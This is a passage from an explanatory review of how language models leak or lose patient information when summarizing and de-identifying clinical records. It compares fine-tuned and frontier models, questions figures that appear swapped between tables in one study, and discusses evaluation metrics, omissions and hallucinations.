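All six models in the 2025 study are now out of date, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published the same experiment on hospital summaries with current models. In the nearest follow-up, *Investigating Privacy Preservation of Language Models in Legal Text Summarization*, the same researchers (Hughes, Ma and Aletras, 2026) again conclude that models often cannot keep personal details out of legal summaries, though they call the study preliminary.

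Other recent tests cover related tasks. *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes* (2026) compares how well five language models remove identifiers from clinical notes without summarizing them. GPT-4o leaked the least, and MedGemma 27B, Google's open-weight medical model, kept the notes most useful for two text-analysis tasks. Guan and colleagues measure both privacy and clinical usefulness in answers to medical questions. The systems they consider look up passages in patient records before answering, so a model can reveal something about a patient even when the question was not about that patient.

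Newer models probably leak fewer identifying details when instructed to leave them out. In the 2025 results, the two frontier models followed the private instruction far better than the small ones, and models have become much better at following instructions since. But the instruction only covers the details it lists. A model that follows it perfectly can still release Ruth's occupation and her brother's death, because neither is on the list.

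A hospital can measure leaks itself without waiting for new published figures. It can put invented identities into a few hundred of its own de-identified records and have its current model summarize them under the instruction it plans to use. An exact search for the invented names and dates would then give a minimum leak rate, and a detector from a different company could look for reworded details. If the hospital adds invented occupations and family events to the profiles, it could also measure how often the model repeats details it wasn't told to hide.

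## Whether a smaller fine-tuned model can replace a frontier model

Hughes and colleagues fine-tuned the small open-weight models on examples of private summaries because the private instruction had helped those models so little. They concluded that the fine-tuned models are more private than frontier models. The results in their appendix support this for refugee cases but mostly contradict it for hospital records, and some of the figures seem to be in the wrong table.

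### Why a hospital would run its own model

A frontier model normally runs on computers owned by its maker or a cloud company, so a hospital that uses one usually has to send its records to that company. HIPAA allows this if the company works for the hospital under a suitable contract, but many hospitals' own data policies restrict it.

Cost can be another reason to use a local model. *SHIELD* (Posada, Datta and colleagues, 2026) estimated that it would cost roughly $694,000 to have Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, mark the identifiers in all of Stanford Medicine's clinical text, about 158 billion tokens. Nearly all of that was for the model's output, because a structured list of identifiers can take more tokens than the text itself. A hospital that summarized only the records it planned to release would pay far less, so for summaries the case for a local model depends more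 on control of the data than on price.

A local model also stays the same until the hospital changes it. If a cloud company updates or withdraws a model, the hospital has to measure leaks again.

### How fine-tuning works

Each training example pairs a prompt with the answer the model should give. In the Hughes study, the prompt was an instruction followed by a record containing an invented identity, and the answer was the original record's summary, which already had blanks in place of names and dates.

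The model takes in the record and the start of the target summary, then assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training software adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the target's next token more likely. If the target for Ruth Calloway's record began "An adult in late middle age", this adjustment would lower the chance of the model starting with "A 61-year-old beekeeper". Over thousands of pairs of records and summaries, a model could learn to leave out occupations and family deaths without anyone having to list them. But it also learns whatever else the targets have in common, including their length and any identifying details they still contain.

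Adjusting all the parameters of even a small model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original parameters and trains a small correction to them. A model stores most of its parameters in large grids of numbers called matrices. For a matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns, LoRA trains two thin matrices, *B* with *d* rows and *r* columns and *A* with *r* rows and *k* columns. The model then uses

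*W* + (α/*r*)*BA*

in place of *W*. The number *r* is the rank, and α sets the strength of the correction. Hughes and colleagues set both to 16. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, a common size in a model with 8 billion parameters, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while *A* and *B* together hold 131,072, less than 1 percent as many.

The researchers fine-tuned all four open-weight models. They trained separate models for medicine and law, making one pass through 3,436 hospital records for medicine and 1,184 refugee cases for law.

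Fine-tuning adds a privacy risk because a model can memorize its training text. If a hospital trains a model on real names, the model might later reveal one patient's details in another patient's summary. Training on invented identities, as in this study, avoids most of that risk. But the fine-tuned 70B model once produced the header of a record for an "Ethan Fraser", with a unit number, a date of birth, and admission and discharge dates. The header was not in the fine-tuning data. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the model either made it up or reproduced it from its original training data.

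### What fine-tuning did to the leak rates

This table compares three models before and after fine-tuning, all given the plain private instruction. Each cell shows the leaked-documents ratio, followed by the private-token ratio in parentheses, both as percentages.

| Model | Hospital records, before | Hospital records, after | Refugee cases, before | Refugee cases, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 89.26 (17.60) | 99.17 (25.74) | 87.50 (21.69) | 0.66 (0.20) |
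| Qwen-2.5 7B | 90.63 (22.51) | 96.82 (20.95) | 90.13 (26.33) | 6.58 (1.02) |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 93.53 (6.65) | 92.83 (18.52) | 88.16 (9.93) | 1.97 (0.11) |

On refugee cases, fine-tuning almost eliminated leaks, and all three fine-tuned models did far better than DeepSeek-Chat, which leaked in 21.09 percent of summaries at best. On hospital records, fine-tuning left the share of summaries with leaks about the same or higher, and it nearly tripled the private-token ratio of Qwen-2.5 14B. With the same instruction and no fine-tuning, DeepSeek-Chat leaked in 47.43 percent of hospital summaries. Its private-token ratio was 1.85 percent, lower than that of any fine-tuned model.

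In the hospital results, all three fine-tuned models also had higher private-token ratios than their untuned versions when anonymizing was a separate step, whether it came before or after summarizing. When Llama-3.1 8B anonymized after summarizing, fine-tuning raised the ratio from 9.65 to 33.15 percent.

The one hospital result that favors fine-tuning comes from the step-by-step questions. These are the published figures for the fine-tuned models:

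| Fine-tuned model, step-by-step questions | Hospital records | Refugee cases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 11.18 (3.41) | 96.83 (17.30) |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 29.61 (4.87) | 98.90 (16.09) |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 10.53 (4.83) | 95.87 (17.54) |

Taken at face value, the figures show that the five questions cut the share of Qwen-2.5 14B's hospital summaries that leaked from 92.83 to 10.53 percent, but raised the share of its refugee summaries that leaked from 1.97 to 95.87 percent. There is no obvious reason why the same questions would have opposite effects on the two kinds of document.

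### Two sets of figures have probably changed places

A simpler explanation is that someone entered the hospital figures in the refugee table and the refugee figures in the hospital table. The arithmetic supports this. A leaked-documents ratio is a whole number of summaries divided by the number tested, so we can infer the number tested from the percentages. Many ratios in the refugee table are fractions of 152, and many in the hospital table are fractions of 726, though the paper describes larger test sets of 303 and 743 documents. But in the hospital table, 11.18 and 10.53 percent match 17 and 16 out of 152, and neither matches a whole number out of 726. In the refugee table, the three figures for the questions match 703, 718 and 696 out of 726, and none matches a whole number out of 152.

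The private-token ratios also seem to be listed under the wrong dataset. Only 10.53 percent of Qwen-2.5 14B's hospital summaries are reported to have leaked, yet the average across all its hospital summaries was 4.83 percent of the record's identifying words. If both figures are right, the summaries that leaked repeated about 46 percent of those words on average. That is hard to believe for hospital records but more plausible for refugee cases, which contain far fewer personal details.

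The fine-tuned 70B model's results add to the suspicion. In the refugee table, its row for the step-by-step questions (11.18 percent, with a private-token ratio of 3.41) is identical to the 8B model's row in the hospital table. Its other three rows are close to the 8B model's rows in the refugee table. Someone may have copied the 8B results into the 70B rows before the 8B figures for the two tables were swapped.

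Swapping the rows back removes the contradiction. The fine-tuned models would then leak in about 88 to 99 percent of hospital summaries with every method, and in fewer than 30 percent of refugee summaries. Only the original results could confirm the swap, and until someone checks them, a hospital should not rely on the 10.53 percent figure.

Other figures also raise doubts. Qwen-2.5 14B's hospital results are exactly 2.00 points below those of Qwen-2.5 7B on both measures, whether anonymizing happens before or after summarizing. Two separately trained models are very unlikely to differ by the same amount four times. The hospital privacy table has no row for the 70B model, which Hughes and colleagues chose as their best fine-tuned model. The text gives only its true positive rate, 0.01 percent.

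According to the main text, fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 14B also lowered the leaked-documents ratio by 66.0 compared with DeepSeek-Chat when both had example summaries. DeepSeek-Chat's ratio with examples was 61.99 percent on hospital records and 45.57 percent on refugee cases, so neither could fall by 66 points. The appendix has no results for any fine-tuned model with examples.

The 2024 version of the study made the more modest claim that open-weight models "can match" commercial ones when fine-tuned or prompted with examples. But Hughes and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama-3.1 70B increased its leaks on the medical tasks when the model anonymized the record before summarizing it. They suggested that the model had already seen the data in its original training, and that training on it again did harm.

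### Why the hospital models may have learned to leak

The training summaries are a likely cause. Hospital staff wrote them for use in care, and blanking out names and dates left other personal details in place. For example, the sample target printed in the paper begins with "Mr." and a blank, which reveals the patient's sex. The private instruction prohibits any sign of gender, so training on such pairs teaches the model to violate it.

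This could explain why nearly every summary contains a leak, but does not fully explain private-token ratios of 20 or 30 percent. The study's unexplained limit of 1,024 tokens may have contributed. If the limit covered the record and the summary together, an average hospital record would have filled it, leaving the model no summary to learn from. But refugee cases are longer than hospital records, and the models trained on them clearly learned to write short summaries.

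To try fine-tuning, a hospital would need better target summaries, in which a person had removed or blurred everything the released summaries must not reveal. For Ruth's record, that would include the bees and the brother's death. Nobody appears to have fine-tuned a model on a large set of clinical summaries written to that standard.

### Better summaries, or closer imitations?

Hughes and colleagues also report that fine-tuning improved the quality of the summaries. They compared each summary with the one that came with the document, using two metrics. ROUGE counts the words and word sequences that the two summaries share, and BERTScore uses a language model to measure how similar their meanings are.

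On hospital records, the gains were small and uneven. With the private instruction, fine-tuning raised BERTScore from 79.77 to 83.17 for Qwen-2.5 7B and from 80.96 to 83.30 for Llama-3.1 8B, but barely changed it for Qwen-2.5 14B. The best frontier-model score was 82.11. On ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, Qwen-2.5 7B improved and the other two got worse. According to the paper's text, Qwen-2.5 14B had the highest BERTScore on hospital records, at 81.59, but that is the lowest of the twelve fine-tuned scores in the appendix.

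On refugee cases, the fine-tuned models scored between 15.24 and 40.17 on ROUGE-L, while no frontier model scored above 7.14. Most of this gap could come from length, because the reference summaries average only 20 words. ROUGE, as researchers usually report it, combines the share of the reference's words that appear in the summary with the share of the summary's words that match the reference. A 200-word summary that includes all 20 words of the reference in the right order therefore scores only about 18, while a 20-word summary that gets half the words right scores 50. A fine-tuned model has been trained on more than a thousand of these very short summaries, but a frontier model given only an instruction to summarize has no indication that the summary should be that short.

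Length may also account for much of the privacy gain, since a 20-word summary has little room for a name, an age and a birthplace. The study did not test this by asking GPT-4o for a 20-word summary. The hospital targets, at 375 words, have plenty of room for identifying details.

Human raters slightly preferred the fine-tuned 70B model's summaries to DeepSeek-Chat's, so the evidence of quality goes beyond similarity to a reference. But neither automatic measure shows whether a summary is correct, and a model can score better just by writing more like the hospital's own doctors.

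### Fine-tuning for medical questions

Guan and colleagues provide more consistent evidence that fine-tuning can reduce leaks, although their models answered questions about a record rather than summarizing it. They built their test, MedPriv-Bench, from published case reports, which describe patients without naming them. A language model first rewrote each report to include invented sensitive facts, such as that a patient was living in a car and could not refrigerate his injections. It then wrote a question that is easier to answer well with those facts in mind, such as what to consider when planning his discharge. Finally, it wrote a five-point marking scheme and a reference answer that used the facts without stating them, in this case by recommending safe storage for his medicines.

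GPT-5.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus then both had to approve each answer before it went into the benchmark, and nurses and nursing research students reviewed a fifth of the material. The finished benchmark has 2,938 questions, 738 of them for testing. In the tests, GPT-5-mini scored each answer for utility, and a small classifier identified which invented facts it revealed.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Med42-v2-8B, a medical version of Llama 3, on 885 questions with reference answers. They used LoRA with the same rank as in the Hughes study. The table compares the results with those of several commercial and open-weight models that were only instructed to protect the patient's privacy.

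| Model | Utility, out of 5 | Answers with a leak | Facts leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Med42-v2-8B, no privacy instruction | 3.87 | 85.5% | 72.8% |
| Med42-v2-8B, privacy instruction | 3.71 | 81.3% | 67.6% |
| Med42-v2-8B, fine-tuned | 4.25 | 50.5% | 38.9% |
| Llama3-70B, privacy instruction | 4.06 | 74.1% | 58.9% |
| Llama3-70B, fine-tuned | 4.33 | 56.1% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5-nano, privacy instruction | 4.88 | 54.6% | 42.7% |
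| Claude Haiku 4.5, privacy instruction | 4.60 | 61.4% | 48.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, privacy instruction | 4.63 | 80.2% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, privacy instruction | 4.32 | 93.2% | 86.5% |

Fine-tuning helped the 8B model far more than the instruction did, and improved utility and privacy at once. The headline fall from 72.8 to 38.9 percent refers to facts, however. Half of the fine-tuned model's answers still revealed at least one of them. (The study also tested a defense that adds random noise, which leaked less but made the answers much less useful.)

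The result also depends on random choices made during fine-tuning. Guan and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning twice with different starting numbers, or seeds. Those runs leaked 49.5 and 51.0 percent of the facts, and the average utility of all three runs was 4.12. The headline figures come from the best run. On average, the fine-tuned 8B model leaked in 57.8 percent of its answers, slightly more than GPT-5-nano did with an instruction alone.

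More training data did not clearly reduce leakage. With a quarter of the examples, about 220, the model leaked 51.4 percent of the facts, about the same as the two worse runs trained on all 885. That is encouraging for a hospital that can prepare only a few hundred pairs, but it also suggests that adding more pairs of the same kind would not bring leakage close to zero.

Of the benchmark's four categories, indirect identifiers and signs of prominence, such as a home in a remote island village, matter most for release because they are the details most likely to identify someone. Fine-tuning cut the 8B model's leakage of these details from 38.1 to 9.3 percent. The commercial models did about as well without fine-tuning. With the instruction alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 36.1 to 6.2 percent and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 74.2 to 10.3 percent. They did much worse on mental health, where Claude Haiku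 4.5 still leaked 61.1 percent of the facts.

The rise in utility, like the ROUGE scores in the Hughes study, may partly reflect imitation. The same process produced the training answers and the marking schemes, so the fine-tuned model was trained to make the kinds of points that earn marks. A test with questions and marking schemes written by doctors would show how much of the gain was real.

The leak rates are uncertain too, because the classifier makes more mistakes with some models than with others. When human raters checked 50 answers from each of seven models, they found leaks in 41 percent of GPT-5-nano's answers, while the classifier found them in 28 percent. For Qwen 3.6, the raters also found leaks in 41 percent of answers, but the classifier found them in 80 percent. By the raters' count, GPT-5-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama3-70B and Qwen 3.6 were about equal, at 38 to 41 percent.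 The raters did not check the fine-tuned models, so their leak rates by human count are unknown.

A limit on length worked better than fine-tuning. When the researchers told GPT-5-nano to protect privacy and keep its answers to 100 words, 14.8 percent of the answers leaked private information and utility was 4.53. Without the limit, its answers ran to about 650 words in the sample that the raters checked. This result makes it more likely that brevity explains much of the improvement on refugee cases. A hospital could set a similar limit on a local model, fine-tuned or not, but the study reports no such test. A discharge summary can't always fit in 100 words, though a summary for release often needs less detail than one for the next doctor.

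GPT-5-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash are small, inexpensive models, and their makers have much stronger ones. No published study appears to compare a fine-tuned open-weight model with the strongest current models at writing private clinical summaries. Such a comparison would probably favor the frontier models more than the 2025 results did.

### Small models that only find identifiers

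The evidence for small local models is much stronger for finding identifiers in an existing text than for writing a private summary. Finding identifiers is easier because the model only has to decide whether each word belongs to a name, a date or another listed category, without judging which medical facts matter or expressing them in new words.

*Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) compared models of very different sizes on American discharge summaries with invented identifiers. It measured recall, the share of identifying words a model finds, and precision, the share of the words it marks that are identifying.

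| Model | Precision | Recall | Words per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2,048 |
| Llama-8B, fine-tuned | 0.97 | 0.97 | 423 |
| Llama-70B, prompted with one example | 0.75 | 0.97 | 10 |

BERT, Google's small 2018 language model, found more identifiers than Llama-70B, a model hundreds of times its size, and mistook far fewer harmless words for identifiers. BERT would process an average hospital record from the Hughes study in about a second, while Llama-70B would need three minutes on two data-center processors. The comparison somewhat favors BERT because it was trained on 1,000 summaries whose identifiers came from the same name-generating software as those in the test.

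That advantage disappeared when BERT, which had been trained on American identifiers, was tested on names, addresses and other identifiers typical of Mandarin, Spanish, Hindi, French and Bengali speakers. Its recall fell to between 0.75 and 0.83, while Llama-70B's stayed between 0.95 and 0.97. A hospital using this version of BERT would have protected some groups of patients much less well than others. Zambare and colleagues largely fixed this by training BERT on more varied identifiers. Recall rose above 0.99, and it stayed above 0.97 in nearly every test on a group left out of the training.

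Posada and colleagues distilled Gemini 2.5 Flash into a smaller model, DeBERTa v3 (184 million parameters), by training it to mark the same identifiers that Gemini had marked in about 13,000 Stanford notes. They tested both models on SHIELD, a separate set of 1,381 varied notes with 10,229 identifiers checked by people. Averaged over nine categories, recall was 0.81 for the smaller model and 0.90 for Gemini.

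The small model runs on an ordinary workstation, but its errors are serious for a text that will leave the hospital. It found 94 percent of dates, 88 percent of patients' names and only 55 percent of locations. The best of the four large models in the study found 66 percent of locations. The small model found 79 percent of hospital names in SHIELD but only 39 percent in i2b2 2014, an older public collection of notes from outside Stanford, so another hospital would have to test the model on its own text before using it.

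Rorris, Stanitsa and colleagues (2026), in *Morpheus*, combined small language models with hand-written rules and lists of Greek institutions and medical terms. The system runs on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory and takes about three seconds per note. On 500 artificial Greek discharge summaries, it removed 96.59 percent of identifiers (98.49 percent of direct ones and 93.42 percent of indirect ones). But 42 percent of the notes contained at least one identifier or part of one afterward. Most of the remaining identifiers came from the hospital's letterhead, and no patient's full name remained. Three notes revealed a complete detail connected to the patient: two had a relative's telephone number and one had a companion's surname.

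The system also altered 2.82 percent of the medical terms the researchers checked, mostly drug names and diseases named after people. Because Morpheus replaces identifiers with realistic fake ones, it can swap the surname in a disease's name for another with no visible sign of the change. A model that summarized the altered note might then report a disease that does not exist. If such a tool were run on the finished summary instead, a reviewer could at least compare the result with the original record.

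None of the three studies tested its tools on summaries written by a language model, where an identifier may appear in new words. The categories of identifier are also narrow. In the Greek study, the indirect identifiers are dates of care, clinicians' names and the hospital's details, so a tool of this kind, like the private instruction, would leave in Ruth's beekeeping and her brother's death.

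## Checking that the medical content survives

A summary with no leaks can still be useless or dangerous if the model left out or changed medical facts. Morpheus, the Greek de-identification system, altered almost 3 percent of the medical terms its developers checked, and a leak count would not have revealed this. Researchers often check content by measuring how closely each summary resembles one written by a doctor. These scores are easy to calculate, but they are a poor measure of whether the summary is safe to act on.

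### What ROUGE and BERTScore measure

ROUGE, the measure of shared wording, comes in several versions. ROUGE-1 counts single words, while ROUGE-L uses the longest shared series of words, with or without gaps. The usual score combines precision (*P*), the share of the summary that matches the reference, with recall (*R*), the share of the reference that matches the summary:

*F* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

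Suppose the reference summary for Ruth Calloway reads:

> The patient went home with two epinephrine injectors and a daily antihistamine. She must not take beta blockers.

Beta blockers, which doctors prescribe for high blood pressure and heart disease, can make epinephrine less effective in an emergency. Here are the scores, out of 100, for three summaries a model might write:

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
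|---|---|---|
| The same text without the word "not" | 97 | 97 |
| The first sentence only | 80 | 80 |
| "Discharged with an antihistamine to take every day and two epinephrine pens. Avoid beta blockers." | 48 | 30 |

The only safe summary of the three has the lowest score. If the next doctor followed the first summary, they would prescribe a drug that could kill the patient. That summary scores 97 because all 17 of its words appear in the same order in the 18-word reference.

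BERTScore copes better with rewording. A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. For each token in the reference, the metric finds the most similar token in the summary, and the average of these similarities is the recall:

*R* = (1/*m*) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₘ are the vectors for the reference's tokens, and the *y*ⱼ are the vectors for the summary's tokens. Precision is the same calculation in the other direction. "Pens" now gets credit for matching "injectors", but "not" is still only one token among many. Words with different clinical consequences can also have similar vectors, because people use them in similar sentences. Kahl and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, describe a summary that listed a patient's moderate aortic stenosis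 (a narrowed heart valve) as severe. BERTScore would probably treat "moderate" and "severe" as a close match.

Both metrics also depend on the reference being right. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations. Every note differed materially from its transcript, with an average of 10.7 differences per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Some of these differences would be reasonable choices in a short note. But if the reference leaves out an allergy, a summary that mentions it loses marks. A private summary also loses marks for every age and pronoun it correctly leaves out.

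### What de-identification removes by mistake

In *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025) had people read the errors instead of relying on a similarity score. The systems in the study removed identifiers from full records and did not summarize them, but a hospital that anonymizes a text before or after summarizing it also risks losing medical content.

The study used 204 letters referring patients to rheumatologists in Alberta and 2,000 American discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records. The researchers filled both with invented identifiers. Many of the letters were scans, some handwritten, so their text contained recognition errors. The systems included Llama-3.3 70B, given an instruction with one example; ClinicalBERT, a small model trained on clinical text; Deidentify, which combines neural networks with rules; and Presidio.

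By the usual measures, Llama was far ahead on the letters. It found 99 percent of the identifying words (recall), and 75 percent of the words it removed were identifying (precision). No other system's precision was above 27 percent. On the discharge summaries, ClinicalBERT did best, with 95 percent recall and 89 percent precision, compared with 94 percent recall and 73 percent precision for Llama.

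These measures count every wrongly removed word equally, whether it is "the" or the "stop" in "stop smoking". The researchers therefore drew a random sample of 500 wrongly changed words for three systems on each collection. A computer scientist and a physician judged whether each change affected clinical meaning. Physicians then rated a change as severe if it could affect diagnosis or treatment.

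On the letters, 89 of Llama's 500 errors changed clinical meaning, 67 of them severely. For Deidentify the count was 22, and for ClinicalBERT combined with Presidio it was 14. Llama looks like the most harmful system by this comparison, but it made far fewer errors in total. Multiplying each system's total by the share of its sample that changed meaning gives a rough estimate of the damage:

| Text and system | Words wrongly changed | Changed meaning, of 500 | Severe, of 500 | Estimated total changing meaning | Estimated total severe |
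|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, Llama-3.3 | 2,404 | 89 | 67 | 430 | 320 |
| Letters, Deidentify | 18,485 | 22 | 15 | 810 | 550 |
| Letters, ClinicalBERT and Presidio | 29,609 | 14 | 10 | 830 | 590 |
| Discharge summaries, Llama-3.3 | 50,158 | 252 | 195 | 25,300 | 19,600 |
| Discharge summaries, Deidentify | 31,381 | 444 | 387 | 27,900 | 24,300 |
| Discharge summaries, ClinicalBERT | 16,532 | 263 | 218 | 8,700 | 7,200 |

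Llama probably changed the meaning about twice per letter, compared with about four times for each of the other two systems. This estimate assumes that the 500 words fairly represent all of a system's errors and that each word is a separate error, although removing a two-word drug name counts as two. Sampling error alone could put the total number of changes in meaning anywhere from about 350 to 510 for Llama and from 500 to 1,400 for the others.

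The estimate also depends on what counts as an identifier. Most of the sampled errors by the other two systems, 319 and 328 out of 500, removed details of clinics and clinicians, which should have stayed in the letters under the study's rules. Those mostly harmless errors made the harmful share look small. When the researchers reclassified these details as identifiers and tested 100 letters again, Llama wrongly changed 7,291 words, Deidentify 9,387 and the combined system 15,992. Nobody reviewed the errors in this second test for clinical meaning, so Llama's advantage might shrink or disappear when clinic and clinician details count as identifiers.

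ClinicalBERT made about four changes of meaning per discharge summary, about a third as many as Llama. However, its original training data included MIMIC-III, so a hospital shouldn't expect the same result on its own records. Llama and Deidentify made about 13 and 14 changes per discharge summary, respectively, far more than the two and four they made per letter. ClinicalBERT combined with Presidio made roughly as many changes per letter as ClinicalBERT made per discharge summary.

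In Aghakasiri and colleagues' table, 68 to 87 percent of the changes that affected clinical meaning were severe. On the letters, these severe changes made up only 2 to 13 percent of all the wrongly changed words. In their text, however, they write that 70 to 80 percent of wrongly changed words caused changes that doctors considered serious.

### Measuring lost information automatically

A hospital can't pay physicians to read every change, so researchers have looked for a metric to use instead. In one earlier proposal, a model predicts which diagnosis codes from ICD-10, the international list of diseases, apply to the text before and after de-identification. The score is the Jaccard similarity of the two predictions, which is the number of codes in both divided by the number in either. If the model predicts mastocytosis, anaphylaxis and high blood pressure before de-identification, but only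 the first two after, the score is 2/3.

This metric can miss an important change if the change doesn't affect any code. Deleting Ruth's dose, her tryptase result or the warning about beta blockers could leave the score at a perfect 1. The predicted codes can also change when nothing important has been lost. On the letters, the average overlap was between 55 and 71 percent, which would imply enormous damage if the codes were reliable.

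Aghakasiri and colleagues propose an alternative called Clinical Information Retention Evaluation (CIRE). Software aligns the original text with the de-identified version and splits both into matching pieces. Llama-3.3 then classifies each pair by whether de-identification removed or changed anything clinically meaningful, and the score is the share of pairs with no such loss or change. The paper describes the method as sentence-level, but the pieces are 20 tokens long because the scanned letters had few recognizable sentence boundaries. In a small comparison, using whole sentences gave almost the same accuracy.

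To test both metrics, experts labeled 6,720 sentences from 40 documents. The researchers used 20 of the letters to develop CIRE's instruction and kept ten letters and ten discharge summaries for the test. These are the correlations with the experts' labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

| Metric | Letters | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis-code overlap | −0.34 | 0.04 |
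| CIRE | 0.78 | 0.40 |

CIRE is clearly better, although the test was small. CIRE is much less reliable at identifying particular errors. On the letters used to develop the instruction, it missed 36 of the 89 changes that experts had marked, though 53 of its 59 alarms were correct. On discharge summaries that Llama had de-identified, only 8 of its 72 alarms were correct.

An average over a whole document also hides rare but serious errors. A record with 200 pieces still scores 99.5 percent after losing the one that contains a drug allergy. Zambare and colleagues, from the same research group, later reported CIRE scores of 0.98 or 0.99 for 13 of the 14 systems they tested. One of those 13 was pyDeid, a rule-based program, even though a third of the words it removed were not identifying.

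CIRE's ranking of systems also depends on which model it uses. The ranking stayed the same when two Qwen models replaced Llama-3.3, but with the small Llama-3.1 8B, the combination of ClinicalBERT and Presidio fell from first place to last. Aghakasiri and colleagues report only that the ranking did not change. With Llama-3.3, CIRE also ranks that combination above Llama on the letters, the reverse of the estimated totals above. The evidence that Llama did the least damage is therefore suggestive at best.

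CIRE would need changes before a hospital could use it on private summaries. It compares two nearly identical texts piece by piece, but a summary rewords and reorders the record. Its instruction also counts a removed age as a clinical loss and most removed dates as harmless. A private summary of Ruth's record would lose marks for giving her age as "late middle age", but not for leaving out the date her doctor needs to time the next blood test.

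### Errors that occur without any privacy instruction

Even in ordinary summaries, language models leave out relevant information (omissions) and add statements that the source document does not support (hallucinations).

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 summarize the notes from 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Doctors training in emergency medicine then compared each summary with its note. They found omissions in 47 percent of summaries, hallucinations in 42 percent and inaccuracies, meaning statements that the note contradicted, in 10 percent. Only a third had no errors. Most errors were minor, with an average potential for harm of 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 7. But two omissions could have caused permanent harm. One summary left out that staff had activated the hospital's emergency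 response for strokes, and another left out a patient's eye pressure reading.

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower hallucination rate, 1.47 percent. The rate comes from a framework that Dominic Pimenta's company Tortus AI developed to test its note-writing software. Doctors checked 450 notes, mostly written by GPT-4, on mock primary care consultations. The rate is low mainly because it is a percentage of sentences rather than notes. Each note had about 29 sentences, so if hallucinations were scattered at random, about 35 percent of notes would contain at least one, which is close to the emergency department figure. Such differences in what is counted may explain much of the range in published hallucination rates, which *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026) gives as 1.47 to 61.6 percent.

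The omission rate in the same study was 3.45 percent, but its denominator is the number of sentences in the consultation transcripts, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. The counts are clearer. Doctors marked 191 hallucinations and 1,712 omissions, and classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They classed 84 hallucinations (44 percent) and 286 omissions (17 percent) as major. A hallucination was therefore more likely to be major, as Asgari and colleagues emphasize, but there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations.

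These totals combine 18 experiments, including one on notes with deliberate errors and one on clinician-written notes, so they don't describe any single system. The instructions given to the model greatly affected the number of errors. Revising a detailed prompt reduced major omissions across 25 notes from 24 to 10 and major hallucinations from 4 to 1. When the model instead had to extract a list of facts before writing the note, major omissions rose to 47 and major hallucinations to 25.

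Newer models still omit a lot. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a record a clinician would include in a summary. Their system takes the 100 highest-ranked sentences from a record and has a language model check whether the summary covers each one. Two clinicians reviewed the system's top ten suspected omissions for each of 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary. When a language model, rather than the trained model, judged the importance of the sentences, the average was 3.3. These counts are minimums because the clinicians reviewed only what each system had flagged.

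Omissions also outnumber hallucinations in hospital use. Lin and colleagues report that in the Kahl study, ten physicians gave 147 sets of feedback on AI summaries of patients' charts, noting 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o's summaries at a Dutch hospital were about as correct as physicians' but less complete. Of the 20 least complete, ten lacked part of the clinical course and nine lacked the management plan. The reviewers reported no hallucinations, but they could easily have missed plausible ones because they did not have the full records.

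A second language model may not reliably notice when a summary has left something out. Fox and colleagues, who work for a company that evaluates AI systems, tested this with 500 pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, using eight ways of asking. The models gave the flawed note a lower score than the correct one in 79 to 94 percent of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50 to 63 percent when it was an omission, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

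Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the source and then checked the note for each one. Listing facts seems to help a model check a note, although it made the notes worse when a model wrote them in the Tortus study. The more sensitive of the two versions still caught only 36.9 percent of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of complete notes, so a hospital could use this method to help a human reviewer but not to replace one.

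### Separating privacy losses from ordinary errors

None of these error studies tested summaries written under a privacy instruction, so their rates are only a baseline. To measure how much medical content such an instruction removes, a hospital could have the same model summarize each record twice, once with the instruction and once without, and compare both summaries with the record. A fact missing from both is probably an ordinary omission, but the instruction may be responsible if the fact is missing only from the summary written under it. Because a model's output also varies from one run to the next, the hospital would need to compare rates across many records, not just one pair of summaries.

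Some losses are intentional. Changing "beekeeper" to "outdoor work" costs Ruth's summary some detail in return for privacy. Leaving out the beta blocker warning gains nothing, since it doesn't help anyone identify her. Counting these two losses together would make a careful private summary look as bad as a careless one. (Adding random noise to protect privacy can introduce medical errors of its own.)

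Privacy measures can also cause hallucinations. Williams and colleagues used notes from which software had removed identifiers and, in some places, medical content. The most common type of hallucination, with 15 cases, was GPT-4 filling in these gaps, despite instructions not to add anything that was not in the note. In the most harmful case, it wrote that a patient had vertigo, probably caused by a stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine.

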